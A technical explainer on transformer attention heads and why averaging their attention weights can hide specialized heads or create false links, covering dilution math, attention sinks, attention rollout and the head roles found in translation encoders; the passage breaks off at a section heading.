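# Specialized attention heads and the problem with averaging attention across heads

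## What attention heads are and why their weights get averaged

An attention head is one of several parallel units in a layer of a transformer, the neural network design behind most current language models. Each head computes how much information every token of a text (a word or a piece of a word) takes from every other token. These weights are numbers between 0 and 1 that form a table with one row and one column per token, and researchers often read such tables to see which tokens relate to each other. Because a model has dozens or hundreds of heads, a common shortcut is to average all their tables and read the result. This treats all heads alike, but studies since 2019 have found that heads do different jobs and that a few matter far more than the rest for a given task. The average can therefore hide connections that the model depends on and show others that have little effect.

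### How a head computes its weights

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. Its base model turns each token into a vector of 512 numbers and passes the vectors through a stack of layers: six in the encoder, which processes the source sentence, and six in the decoder, which produces the translation. Each encoder layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, followed by a feed-forward network, which processes each token's vector separately. Many later models keep only one of the two stacks; GPT-style language models have only the decoder. In all of them, information moves between tokens through the attention blocks, so these are the obvious place to look for relations between tokens.

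Inside the block, each head multiplies a token's vector by three learned matrices and obtains three shorter vectors: the query, the key and the value (64 numbers each in the base model). To work out what token $i$ takes from the others, the head computes the dot product of $i$'s query with the key of every token $j$. A larger product means a better match. The head then converts the products into shares:

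$$a^{h}_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q^h_i \cdot k^h_j / \sqrt{d_h}\right)}{\sum_m \exp\left(q^h_i \cdot k^h_m / \sqrt{d_h}\right)}$$

Here $a^h_{ij}$ is the attention weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ in head $h$, and $d_h$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The exponential makes every weight positive, and the division makes the weights of token $i$ sum to 1. Together these operations are called the softmax function. The factor $\sqrt{d_h}$ is included to help training. Dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large inputs push the softmax into a range where its gradients almost vanish. The sum runs over the whole text in an encoder, but stops at token $i$ in a GPT-style model, where tokens can't attend to later ones.

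Each row of a head's attention matrix sums to 1, so the head must assign weight to some tokens even when none of them has useful information for the token being processed.

### What a head adds to the layer

A head's output depends on the tokens' value vectors as well as the attention weights. For each token $i$, head $h$ multiplies the value vector of every token by its attention weight and adds up the products to get one result vector $r^h_i$ of 64 numbers. In the 2017 description, the model then joins the eight heads' result vectors into one vector of 512 numbers and multiplies it by a shared output matrix $W_O$.

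This makes it look as if the heads get blended at the end, but Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, pointed out that the operation is a plain sum. Cut $W_O$ into eight blocks of 64 rows. The first block multiplies only the numbers that came from the first head, the second block only those from the second head, and so on:

$$[\,r^1_i,\ r^2_i,\ \dots,\ r^H_i\,]\; W_O \;=\; r^1_i W^1_O + r^2_i W^2_O + \dots + r^H_i W^H_O$$

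The heads therefore run independently, and the layer adds up what they produce. Elhage and colleagues also merge each head's value matrix with its block of the output matrix into a single matrix. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, adopt this rearrangement and write the merged matrix as $W^h_{OV} = W^h_V W^h_O$. The output of the attention block for token $i$ becomes

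$$\text{Attn}(X)_i = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{j} a^h_{ij}\; x_j\, W^h_{OV}$$

where $x_j$ is the vector of token $j$ as it enters the layer. The matrix $W^h_{OV}$ is the head's value-output map. It turns a token that the head reads into the vector that the head adds to the layer's output.

Every contribution from token $j$ to token $i$ has two factors, a weight and a transformed vector, and Elhage and colleagues stress that the two are separable. A head can put a weight of 0.9 on a token and add almost nothing to the output if its value-output map shrinks that token's vector to nearly zero. Another head can put a weight of 0.2 on a token and change the output a good deal. Ferrando and colleagues likewise warn that attention weights alone don't account for the size of the vectors they multiply. People look at the weights anyway, mostly because a table of shares can be plotted and understood at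 a glance, while a value vector is a long list of numbers with no obvious meaning. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) therefore calls the half of a head that computes the weights legible and the half that transforms the vectors opaque.

### From a stack of tables to one map

For a text of $n$ tokens, one layer produces $H$ tables of $n \times n$ attention weights. Lay them on top of one another, go down the stack at each cell and take the mean:

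$$\bar a_{ij} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} a^h_{ij}$$

The result is the head-averaged map of that layer. Some researchers also average over all layers, which gives one map for the whole model. Each row of $\bar a$ still sums to 1, so the map has the same form as the table of a single head, although no head computed it. The average does not use the value-output maps.

Averaging greatly reduces the number of weights to examine. The encoder of the 2017 base model has 48 heads, which produce 43,200 weights for a sentence of 30 tokens; averaging across the heads leaves 900. BERT, an encoder that Google released in 2018 and that much of the research on heads uses, has 144 heads, as Kadem and Zheng note in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026). Examining each head separately would mean looking through 144 pictures for every sentence.

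The mean can also be computed without evidence about which heads are useful. Such evidence, which is needed to select heads or give them unequal coefficients, might come from sentences in which linguists have marked the true links or from experiments that remove tokens and record how the output changes. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, observe that the model already computes attention weights while it generates text, whereas every removal experiment requires another run of the model.

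Averaging can also come from software defaults. In PyTorch, a widely used deep-learning library, the documentation for the *MultiheadAttention* module lists two relevant options, both on by default. `need_weights` returns attention weights along with the normal output, and `average_attn_weights` averages those weights over heads. By default, a programmer therefore gets one table of weights per text, and has to turn off the second option to get one per head. It is hard to tell how much this default affects published work, because PyTorch describes the module as a reference implementation with limited features and directs people who want efficient layers elsewhere.

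Early versions did not offer this choice. In the PyTorch forum thread *Getting nn.MultiHeadAttention attention weights for each head*, a user of version 1.1.0 asked why a layer with 19 heads returned a single table. The documentation did not explain this, so the user could only guess that the table was an average. Version 1.11 added the option, as another user explained to Paul in *MultiheadAttention.forward() got an unexpected keyword argument 'average_attn_weights'*.

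In a third forum thread, *Interpreting averaged attention weights from multihead attention*, a user understands that a linear layer combines the 16 heads of a model, and asks why PyTorch does not weight the heads in the same way when it returns the attention table. As the sum above shows, the output matrix acts on the result vectors, which each head has already computed using its attention weights, and it gives each head a whole matrix rather than one coefficient. The model contains no list of 16 numbers that PyTorch could have used, so anyone who wants a weighted map has to get the coefficients from somewhere else.

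### The average in published work

In *Context-Aware Neural Machine Translation Learns Anaphora Resolution*, Voita, Serdyukov and colleagues (2018) based a linguistic claim on attention averaged over heads. They trained an English–Russian translation model that also receives the previous sentence, which helps because the Russian word for "it" depends on the gender of the noun it stands for, and past-tense verbs agree in gender with "I". They defined attention weights as the average over heads and ranked English words by how much of this weight went to words of the context sentence. "It" came first, with 0.376. They also compared the attention distributions with coreference links (links between a pronoun and what it refers to) and concluded that the model had learned pronoun reference without any component built for it.

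Their analysis ran into two difficulties with the weights. First, most of the attention to the context sentence went to the markers for its beginning and end, not to its words. The team hypothesized that the model puts weight on these uninformative tokens when it needs nothing from the context, as one would expect if a head must always distribute its attention somewhere. Researchers now call such a token an attention sink. The team left the markers and all punctuation out of the count. Second, the model put disproportionate weight on the context when translating short sentences, but the context did not improve those translations to a matching degree.

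The main conclusion probably holds despite both problems. Information from the previous sentence could enter this model only through a single attention layer, whose weights the team averaged. The team also ran a check that did not rely on those weights. When they replaced the previous sentence with a random one, the translation score fell from 30.14 to 29.69 BLEU (a measure of overlap with human translations), close to the 29.46 of a model without context. An ordinary transformer has attention in every layer, so it has no such bottleneck, and it does not come with such a check by default.

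Researchers working on large language models mostly average attention weights for attribution, which means finding which parts of a prompt influenced an answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues call averaging over heads, or over heads and layers, the naive approach and report that it has proved unreliable. Attention rollout, which traces attention through successive layers, also usually starts from head-averaged maps.

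### The complaint of 2019

The best-known objection to averaging came from researchers who had used it themselves. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita, Talbot and colleagues, 2019) shares three authors with the pronoun study, and cites that study and one from the same year by Tang and colleagues as examples of the methods it criticises. It says that earlier analyses used either the average or the maximum of the attention weights over all heads, that neither method "explicitly takes into account the varying importance of different heads", and that both obscure the roles individual heads play.

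The objection also covers taking the maximum across heads, because that is the natural fix for averaging. If only one of eight heads connects two tokens, averaging divides its weight by eight, while the maximum keeps it at full size. But the maximum does the same for every head, so a strong weight in a head the model hardly uses looks just as prominent as one in a head the translation depends on.

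Voita and colleagues estimated the importance of each head using layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a model's output score back through the network and assigns each part a share of it. In each encoder layer, a few heads received much larger shares than all the others. A head's importance depends on the measure and the task. Here, it is the head's estimated contribution to the score of the translation model's top prediction.

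Vaswani and colleagues had already given differences between heads as the reason for using several. A single head combines what it reads into one weighted average over positions, which makes it harder to pick up different kinds of information in different places. They had also noticed, in plots of individual heads, that the heads learn to perform different tasks. The criticism in 2019 was that the usual way of summarising the weights discarded these differences.

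The average can mislead in two ways. A *missed link* is a pair of tokens that an influential head connects but that ranks low in the head-averaged map. A *false link* is a pair that ranks high in the map although no influential head moves information between the two tokens. Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave Phi-3.5-mini, a small language model from Microsoft, a report of an American football game and asked how long kicker Neil Rackers' shortest field goal was. The model answered 21 yards and added that he had made three field goals, of 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head, in layer 19, had put high weights on exactly these three numbers in the report. Two others, in layers 6 and 25, had put high weights on seemingly unrelated passages. If enough heads behave like those two, the numbers rank low in the average and become missed links, while the unrelated passages rank high and become false links.

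The example does not prove that this happened. The plots rescale each head by its own largest weight, so they do not show which head would dominate an average. They also show where the heads attend, not what the answer depended on. Both definitions depend on the word "influential", and nobody can establish influence from the weights alone.

### Whether attention weights explain anything

The question of how to combine heads rests on an older dispute about whether attention weights explain a model's output at all. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that they largely do not. In recurrent networks with an attention layer, the weights agreed only weakly with other measures of a word's importance (on film reviews, the rank correlation with a gradient-based measure was about 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement). Jain and Wallace could also often construct a very different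 set of weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak agreement but disputed the evidence from alternative weights. They objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the network that computes them and built a new set for each text separately, which leaves so much freedom that success is unsurprising. They also argued that attention offers one explanation, which the existence of another does not refute. They then trained whole models to produce deviant weights and used these weights to guide a simpler network that sees each word without its neighbours. In predicting diabetes from hospital records, this network had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy, at most 1) of 0.753 with the original weights and 0.503 with the deviant ones, but on a task about types of anemia the two sets did equally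 well. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, took an intermediate position, concluding that attention is a noisy predictor of importance and not a fail-safe indicator of it.

The networks in the exchange between Jain and Wallace and Wiegreffe and Pinter had one attention distribution per prediction, so the doubts about attention arose even without heads to average. Better head weighting therefore cannot remove those doubts. It can correct for the fact that some heads matter more than others, but it still relies on a head's weights as a sign of what the head contributes. Researchers can test the resulting map using evidence other than the weights. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), which cites both sides of the dispute, does this by deleting a court case's most-attended sentences and checking whether the prediction changes.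 Kadem and Zheng make a similar distinction for heads, where plots of attention are good for forming hypotheses but testing them requires an intervention.

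## What averaging does to the numbers

A head-averaged attention map leaves out the value-output maps. The arithmetic of attention shows when the averaged map is still accurate and how far off it can be otherwise.

### When the mean is the right coefficient

In the sum that gives an attention block's output, the terms that belong to one token $j$ make up its contribution to token $i$:

$$c_{ij} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} a^h_{ij}\, v^h_j, \qquad v^h_j = x_j W^h_{OV}$$

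Here $v^h_j$ is the vector that head $h$ produces from token $j$ with its value-output map. The contribution is also a vector, so comparing it with the single number in an attention map requires a measure of its size, the simplest being its length.

Suppose that all heads had the same value-output map. They would all produce the same vector $v_j$ from token $j$, and it could move outside the sum:

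$$c_{ij} = \Big(\sum_{h} a^h_{ij}\Big)\, v_j = H\,\bar a_{ij}\, v_j$$

The mean weight $\bar a_{ij}$ would then be the correct coefficient, up to the constant factor $H$. The map could still rank two tokens wrongly, because it leaves out the length of $v_j$. A token whose vector is a tenth as long needs ten times the weight to contribute as much.

At least one architecture meets the first condition by design. *Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting* (2019) describes a forecasting model whose heads compute their own attention weights but share one value matrix. The reason given is that with different values in each head, the weights alone would not indicate how important an input is. Sharing the values lets the model combine all heads into a single attention matrix that it really uses. In an ordinary transformer the value-output maps differ, and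 the contribution has an extra term:

$$c_{ij} = H\,\bar a_{ij}\,\bar v_j \;+\; \sum_{h}\big(a^h_{ij}-\bar a_{ij}\big)\big(v^h_j-\bar v_j\big)$$

The vector $\bar v_j$ is the mean of the vectors the heads produce from token $j$. The first term is what a head-averaged map can represent. The second term is a covariance, which is large if the heads that attend to $j$ more than average also produce vectors far from $\bar v_j$. It is zero if all heads give the token the same weight or produce the same vector from it. A specialized head makes this term large if it attends strongly to one kind of token and produces a long vector from it, while the other heads do neither.

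Measuring vector lengths recovers some of this information. *Multiformer* (2022), which presents a speech translation model, measures each head's contribution to the layer by the length of its output vector. This gives one number per head at each position, which can show which heads contribute a lot but not which tokens those contributions came from.

### An example with eight heads

In a hypothetical layer with eight heads, one token can attend to tokens $a$ and $b$, among others. One head puts 0.90 of its attention on $a$ and 0.05 on $b$. The other seven each put 0.02 on $a$ and 0.80 on $b$. Every head produces a vector of length 1 from $a$ and a vector of length 0.05 from $b$.

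| | Token $a$ | Token $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Weight in the first head | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Weight in each of the other seven | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| Mean weight | 0.13 | 0.71 |
| Length of the vector before weighting | 1 | 0.05 |
| Sum of weighted lengths | 1.04 | 0.28 |

In the head-averaged map, $b$ gets more than five times the weight of $a$. By summed length, though, $a$ contributes almost four times as much as $b$. If length is a fair guide to influence here, the averaged map misses the link to $a$ and shows a false link to $b$.

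Adding lengths ignores direction, but vectors that point the same way reinforce each other and vectors that point in opposite ways cancel. In this example, direction cannot change the ranking. The first head alone contributes a vector of length 0.90 from $a$, and the other seven could cancel at most 0.14 of it, so the total contribution of $a$ is at least 0.76. The contribution of $b$ is at most 0.28, even if all its vectors line up. With less extreme numbers, direction could change the ranking.

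The reversal here comes from the lengths of the vectors, though, not from averaging across heads. Every head produces the same two lengths, so multiplying each mean weight by its token's length would repair the ranking (0.13 for $a$ against 0.04 for $b$). We can isolate the error that averaging causes by keeping the weights and changing the lengths. Suppose the first head produces vectors of length 1 from both tokens, and the other seven produce vectors of length 0.05 from both. The summed lengths are now 0.91 for $a$ and 0.33 for $b$, so $a$ still contributes more. But the two tokens have identical lengths in every head, so no per-token length correction can fix the ranking. Recovering the right order from the weights requires knowing that the first head produces longer vectors than the others.

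### Why sinks rank high

Token $b$ resembles an attention sink. Sinks systematically create false links because averaging shrinks a weight that only one head gives but preserves weights that the heads have in common. If all eight heads put half their attention on the first token of the text, the mean weight on that token is still 0.5.

Deleting the sink from the map, as the pronoun study of 2018 did with sentence markers, removes the false link, but the result depends on whether the deletion comes before or after averaging. In the example, deleting $b$ from the averaged map and rescaling the rest to sum to 1 raises the weight of $a$ from 0.13 to 0.44. Deleting $b$ and rescaling within each head before averaging gives $a$ only 0.21. Rescaling first inflates the small remainder of the seven heads that had put most of their attention on $b$, so each counts as much as the head that focuses on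 $a$. Deleting after averaging is a crude form of head weighting, because each head counts in proportion to the attention it gives to tokens other than $b$.

Vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and treat them as tokens, have a related problem. *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (Nozawa, Lin and Ng, 2026) averaged the attention maps of four published vision transformers over a large set of photographs. The maps of three models contained artifacts, which are patches that draw strong attention without marking an object. The fourth model, which has extra tokens called registers, produced clearer maps. Artifact patches tend to have unusually long vectors, so they may still contribute to the output. Their high rank in the map therefore doesn't show whether they are false links.

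### Heads with nothing to read

Some of the misplaced attention comes from heads that detect nothing useful, because their weights must still sum to 1. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) studies this in a model simple enough to analyse exactly. Each artificial text consists of $L$ tokens of random noise, one of which also carries a signal. The signal is a mixture of $F$ hidden features, which are directions that stay the same in every text. The model has to find the token with the signal and output it. Each of its $H$ heads scores the tokens by their dot product with one learned vector and turns the scores into weights with a softmax. The model then averages the heads' outputs.

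There are no value matrices, so the head-averaged map is exact in this model: the output is the sum of the tokens, each multiplied by its mean weight. When the token vectors are very long, the model's error per coordinate is

$$\mathcal{E} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big(\delta_{\ell}-\bar a_{\ell}\big)^2\right]$$

where $\delta_\ell$ is 1 for the relevant token and 0 for all others. Any mean weight on a noise token is therefore a real error in the output. In a full transformer, a value-output map can shrink such tokens, so the same weight might do no harm.

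Suppose the signal points in one direction in half of the texts and in the opposite direction in the rest. A head whose vector matches one of these directions gives the relevant token its highest score in texts where the signal points that way. In the other texts, it gives that token its lowest score, and the softmax spreads the head's attention over the noise tokens. In an idealized case with five tokens and two opposite heads, one head puts all its weight on the relevant token, while the other puts 0.25 on each of the four noise tokens. The mean weight is then 0.5 on the relevant token and 0.125 on each noise token. In a text with the opposite signal, the heads swap roles.

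Sagitova and colleagues prove that when the signal can take opposite directions in this way, the error stays above a positive minimum even if the model learns a fixed coefficient for each head. A coefficient small enough to suppress a head's noise in one text also suppresses its useful contribution in another. Weighting heads by their average importance over many texts has the same problem.

Two changes to the softmax help. Softmax-1 adds a constant to the denominator, so a head's weights can sum to less than 1 and a head without a match can contribute almost nothing. Bayes-softmax divides by the combined scores of all heads, so the heads with the strongest matches in a given text receive most of the weight. Bayes-softmax reaches the lowest possible error when the signal takes a limited number of forms and there is one head for each.

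Sagitova and colleagues also removed heads from trained models one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal did the least damage, and rescaled the output to keep its size. They could remove about $H-F$ heads without a serious loss, because the model needs roughly one head per feature and further heads mostly duplicate what the others have learned. With eight heads and four hidden features, about four heads were enough. Removing more than $H-F$ heads hurt the models with softmax-1 and Bayes-softmax more than the one with the ordinary softmax. Sagitova and colleagues take this as a sign that heads in the two variants are more specialized. Ordinary softmax heads tend to learn mixtures of features.

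The count applies to this artificial task, where the number of features is known, and to a model with one attention layer, no output matrices and no residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output). How much harm redundant heads do also depends on the setting. In theoretical models of another task, in which a transformer learns a linear rule from examples in its prompt, redundant heads become harmless as the models grow. Pruning experiments are needed to determine how many heads are redundant in real transformers.

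### How much contrast the mean loses

If only a few heads carry a signal, the mean dilutes it. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) give a short derivation of how much in *When Does Value-Aware KV Eviction Help?*, a study of how language models can save memory. While generating text, a model stores key and value vectors for all earlier tokens, and some methods discard the tokens that have received the least attention. Zhang and colleagues compare selecting tokens in each head separately with selecting them by a sum over heads. A sum ranks tokens in the same order as a mean, so the result also applies to head-averaged maps.

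A head with no preference among $n$ candidate tokens would give each a weight of $1/n$. We call a token's weight minus $1/n$ its excess. Suppose that $r$ of the $H$ heads give the target token an excess of $\Delta$, and the other heads give it none. The target's excess summed over heads is then $r\Delta$. How well the target stands out depends on the excess a competing, irrelevant token receives, for which there are two extreme cases.

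If every head gives the competitor the same excess $\tau$, these add up to $H\tau$. In a single signal-carrying head, the ratio of target to competitor is $\Delta/\tau$. After summing it is

$$\frac{r\Delta}{H\tau} = \frac{r}{H}\cdot\frac{\Delta}{\tau}$$

so averaging multiplies the contrast by $r/H$. If instead the competitor's excess is random noise, independent between heads, with mean zero and standard deviation $\tau$, positive and negative values partly cancel. The standard deviation of the sum is only $\tau\sqrt{H}$, which gives

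$$\frac{r\Delta}{\tau\sqrt{H}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{H}}\cdot\frac{\Delta}{\tau}$$

If only one of eight heads carries a signal, averaging them reduces the signal's contrast to an eighth against a background the heads share, and to about a third against independent noise. If only one of BERT's 144 heads carried the signal, averaging them all would reduce the contrast to 1/144 in the first case and 1/12 in the second.

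The factor $r/\sqrt{H}$ is a loss only when $r$ is smaller than $\sqrt{H}$. If three of eight heads carry the signal, the factor is 1.06, so the target stands out slightly better in the mean than in a single head. People average repeated measurements for the same reason. When the heads share a background, averaging can never improve the contrast. A shared background cannot raise every token above the average, because the excesses in each head sum to zero over the candidates. It can only raise a few tokens, such as sinks, that receive high attention from most heads, so the harsher factor applies when a missed link is compared with a sink.

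To estimate $r$ in a real model, Zhang and colleagues use the participation ratio, which counts how many heads effectively share the attention to a token:

$$r_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_h p_h^2}$$

Here $p_h$ is head $h$'s share of all the attention that the heads give to the target from the last 64 tokens of the prompt. If $r$ heads share the attention equally and the rest give none, the ratio equals $r$. In the eight-head example, using the weights of the one reading token, the first head's share of the attention to token $a$ is 0.87, and the ratio is about 1.3 out of a possible 8. For token $b$ it is about 7.1. The ratio correctly shows that attention to $a$ comes from essentially one head, but it depends only on weights, so it does not measure whether $b$, which seven heads attend to, is useful. Computing the ratio also requires knowing the target in advance. Zhang and colleagues know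 it because they use a retrieval test, in which the model must find a fact planted in the prompt.

There is reason to expect a small $r$ in long texts. Some models rescale all queries and keys to the same length, so that a score depends only on the angle between them. In such a model, the target is sure to get at least half of a head's attention if its cosine with the query exceeds that of every other token by at least $\ln(n-1)/\sqrt{d_h}$, where $n$ is the number of candidate tokens and $d_h$ is the number of entries in each query vector. With 128 entries, the required gap is 0.41 for 100 candidate tokens and 0.79 for 8,000, so fewer heads can meet the condition as the text grows. The condition is not necessary, however, since a head can find its target with a smaller gap if the remaining tokens score well below the closest competitor.

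Dilution matters more when an answer depends on several tokens. If two tokens each have an independent 80% chance of ranking high enough, both will do so only 64% of the time.

The derivation simplifies heavily by assuming that all signal-carrying heads have the same excess, that the remaining heads give the target nothing, and that the background is either fully shared or fully independent, whereas real models can mix the two. It also compares the mean with a head already known to carry the signal. Searching for that head by taking the maximum over all heads picks up noise as well, because the largest of eight independent noise values is on average 1.4 standard deviations above zero. The derivation covers only attention weights, not what the heads do with the tokens.

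Dilution across heads was a minor problem in the memory experiments. Zhang and colleagues kept 5% of the stored tokens and measured average accuracy on a set of long-text tasks. Accuracy was 7.2% when they selected tokens by accumulated attention. Earlier tokens accumulate more attention because more later tokens can attend to them, and correcting for this added 18.6 points. Using only the attention from the end of the prompt, which is closest to what the model needs when it answers, added another 7.4 points. Zhang and colleagues describe the remaining error, which includes dilution across heads, as small by comparison. The choice of rows to include in a summary of an attention table can therefore matter more than how the summary combines heads.

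### Why sharp heads give a diffuse mean

Head-averaged maps often look blurred, with attention spread over many tokens. Entropy measures this spread. For token $i$ in head $h$ it is

$$S(a^h_i) = -\sum_j a^h_{ij}\log a^h_{ij}$$

It is 0 if all attention goes to one token and reaches its maximum, $\log n$, if attention is equal on all $n$ tokens. Entropy is a concave function, which means that the entropy of a mean is at least as large as the mean of the entropies:

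$$S(\bar a_i) \;\geq\; \frac{1}{H}\sum_h S(a^h_i)$$

Two heads that each put all their attention on a different token have zero entropy, but their mean splits the attention equally between the two tokens. With eight such heads, the mean is spread evenly over eight tokens, although each head attends to only one. The entropy of the mean equals the heads' average entropy only if all heads have identical weights, so the gap between the two measures how much the heads' weights differ.

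Nozawa and colleagues report both sides for two image models with 16 heads in the last layer. The first is a vision transformer trained with DINOv2, a standard method. For the second, they added two training objectives that push heads towards different regions. In one, the model sees a whole image but uses only the five heads that attend most to a randomly chosen box, and its output has to match the output of a second network (the teacher) that sees only the box. In the other, the model uses the heads that attend most outside the box, and its output has to match the teacher's output for the image with the box masked. The entropies are averaged over the ImageNet-1k validation set and scaled so that 1 means perfectly even attention.

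| Model | Mean entropy of single heads | Entropy of the averaged map |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.8841 | 0.9265 |
| DINOv2 with the two added objectives | 0.7492 | 0.9166 |

The second model's heads are much more focused. Their entropy of 0.75 corresponds to even attention over about 52 of the 196 patches in a test image, compared with about 106 for the standard model's heads. The averaged maps barely differ, at about 126 and 133 patches, so someone who saw only those maps would hardly notice that the heads work differently.

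A blurred average can come from diffuse heads as well as sharp ones. The standard model's heads are diffuse, and averaging adds only 0.04 to their entropy. A broad average can also be useful. When Nozawa and colleagues used averaged maps to separate objects from the background, the model with more specialized heads did better, because different heads covered different parts of the scene. But the same average would not reliably show which patch a particular head had used.

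### Errors that multiply across layers

Above the first layer, a position's vector no longer represents only its own token, because it has already taken in information from others. A high attention weight in layer 6 therefore points to a position, not to a word. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace the weights back to the input. It averages the heads in each layer and mixes the result in equal parts with the identity matrix $I$, which stands for the residual connection:

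$$\hat A^{(l)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bar A^{(l)} + \tfrac{1}{2} I$$

Multiplying these matrices over all layers gives the rollout. For two layers, the entry for target token $t$ and source token $s$ is

$$R_{ts} = \sum_m \hat A^{(2)}_{tm}\,\hat A^{(1)}_{ms}$$

*Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) explains that each term in this product corresponds to one path from the source through a middle position $m$ to the target, and that the path's weight is the product of the weights along it.

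Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small transformer with six layers of eight heads, trained to predict whether the next verb of a sentence is singular or plural. They replaced each input token in turn with a marker for an unknown word and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. In the last layer, the rank correlation between attention and these changes was 0.29 for the raw weights and 0.71 for rollout, so averaging the heads evidently did not prevent a good result. Rollout's advantage over the raw weights nearly disappeared in DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT trained to recognise sentiment. Rollout's correlation with input gradients was only 0.13 in DistilBERT, compared with 0.54 in the small model.

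The product of averaged matrices treats all combinations of heads alike. Leaving out the residual part, a path from $s$ through $m$ to $t$ has the weight

$$\bar a^{(2)}_{tm}\,\bar a^{(1)}_{ms} = \frac{1}{H^2}\sum_{g}\sum_{h} a^{(2,g)}_{tm}\,a^{(1,h)}_{ms}$$

where $h$ runs over the heads of the lower layer and $g$ over those of the upper one. Every lower head is paired with every upper head, as if each upper head read everything that each lower head had added. In the model, what travels along the path through heads $h$ and $g$ is

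$$a^{(2,g)}_{tm}\,a^{(1,h)}_{ms}\; x_s\, W^{(1,h)}_{OV}\, W^{(2,g)}_{OV}$$

if one leaves aside the feed-forward network and the normalization steps between the two layers. The product of the two value-output maps can be zero even when both weights are 1.

Suppose a model has two layers with two heads each. In the lower layer, head P moves information from the source to the middle position with weight 1, and head Q ignores the source. In the upper layer, head R attends from the target to the middle position with weight 1, and head S ignores the middle position. Averaging the heads gives each step a weight of 0.5, so the path from source to target gets 0.25. But if P writes only to the second half of the middle position's vector and R reads only the first half, nothing P took from the source reaches the target, and the path's weight is still 0.25. Including the residual connection lowers each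 step to 0.25 and the path to 0.0625. That is still about twice the 1/30 each token would get if attention were spread evenly over a 30-token text, so the source and target could rank high as a pair and be mistaken for a real link.

However, the feed-forward network between the two attention blocks processes the middle position's vector and could copy what P wrote into the half that R reads. Abnar and Zuidema cite this mixing as a reason to be cautious about treating heads as isolated units, and they average the heads "for simplicity". They also offer a single-head version, which multiplies one head's weights by the rollout of all layers below it. Those layers still have their heads combined, so this version separates heads only in the top layer. Their other method, attention flow, treats weights as capacities, like the widths of pipes, and computes the largest flow from target to source.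 It also keeps the false path. With the residual part included, it gives the path between P and R a value of 0.25, the smallest capacity along it. *GMAR* (2025) changes the averaging step by weighting the heads by gradients before rolling them out.

Recent papers still use plain averages across heads to compute rollout. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) applies rollout to a twelve-layer vision transformer because the attention matrices are part of the route by which image patches reach the classifier. But rollout measures only how much attention passes along that route, not what information the heads carry. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026), which also averages heads, states that attention matrices alone cannot describe how the vectors develop, because residual connections, normalization and feed-forward networks change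 them too.

In GPT-style models, rollout has a further bias that arises even when all heads have the same attention pattern. Tokens cannot attend to later ones, so the first token lies on more paths than any other. Take three tokens and two layers in which every head spreads its attention evenly over the tokens it can see. For the third token, rollout gives 0.32 to the first token, 0.24 to the second and 0.44 to the third, although no head gives the first token more attention than the second. Abnar and Zuidema, who tested only encoders, advise correcting for the number of tokens visible at each position before applying rollout to a decoder. The first token is also often an attention sink, and when it is, both effects raise its ranking.

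## What individual heads attend to

The more a model's heads differ in behavior, the more a head-averaged attention map hides. Researchers can study these differences without changing the model by running it on many texts, recording each head's attention weights and looking for rules that describe them.

### Roles in a translation encoder

In 2019, Voita and colleagues examined translation encoders with 48 heads, eight in each of six layers. They trained models to translate English into Russian, German and French on WMT, a standard collection of translated text, and another English–Russian model on film subtitles. They noticed three roles among the heads with the highest importance scores.

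A head counts as positional if its largest weight goes to the same relative position at least 90% of the time. In practice, this position was always the token just before or after the current one. Attention in these heads was also concentrated, with the largest weight averaging more than 0.8 in every positional head.

The test for syntactic heads needs a comparison, because many grammatical relations usually hold at a fixed distance. An English adjective, for example, mostly stands right before its noun, so a head that always attends to the next token would seem to know about adjectives. Voita and colleagues marked the relations in a large set of sentences with an automatic parser. They then counted how often each head's largest weight linked the two words of a relation, leaving out the end-of-sentence marker. A head counts as syntactic if its accuracy is at least 10% higher than that of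 a baseline that always picks the relation's most frequent relative position. For English–Russian, the best heads scored as follows (accuracy in percent, with the baseline after the slash):

| Attention from | WMT | Subtitles |
|---|---|---|
| Verb to its object | 78 / 41 | 61 / 46 |
| Object to its verb | 73 / 41 | 84 / 46 |
| Verb to its subject | 45 / 35 | 77 / 45 |
| Subject to its verb | 52 / 35 | 70 / 45 |
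| Adjective to its noun | 82 / 72 | 81 / 80 |
| Adverb to its verb | 52 / 46 | 42 / 33 |

The heads for objects clearly use more than position, but for adjectives in subtitles, position alone predicts the relation as well as the head does. The results also depend on the training data, especially for attention from verbs to subjects. Voita and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that this relation matters more in subtitles, where only 47% of subjects are in the third person, compared with 91% in WMT.

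In every model, one head in the first layer plays the third role, attending to rare words. Voita and colleagues measured this on subtitles, using only sentences whose rarest token is not among the 500 most frequent. The head's largest weight went to the rarest token in 66% of these sentences and to one of the two rarest in 83%.

When a single head attends strongly to a token, that token can still stand out after some averaging. If the head gives it a weight of 0.8 and the other seven heads in the layer give it zero, the layer's mean is 0.1, which is three times the weight it would get if attention were spread evenly over a 30-token sentence. If the heads in the other layers also give it zero, the mean over all 48 heads is 0.017, half the even weight.

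### An important head with diffuse weights

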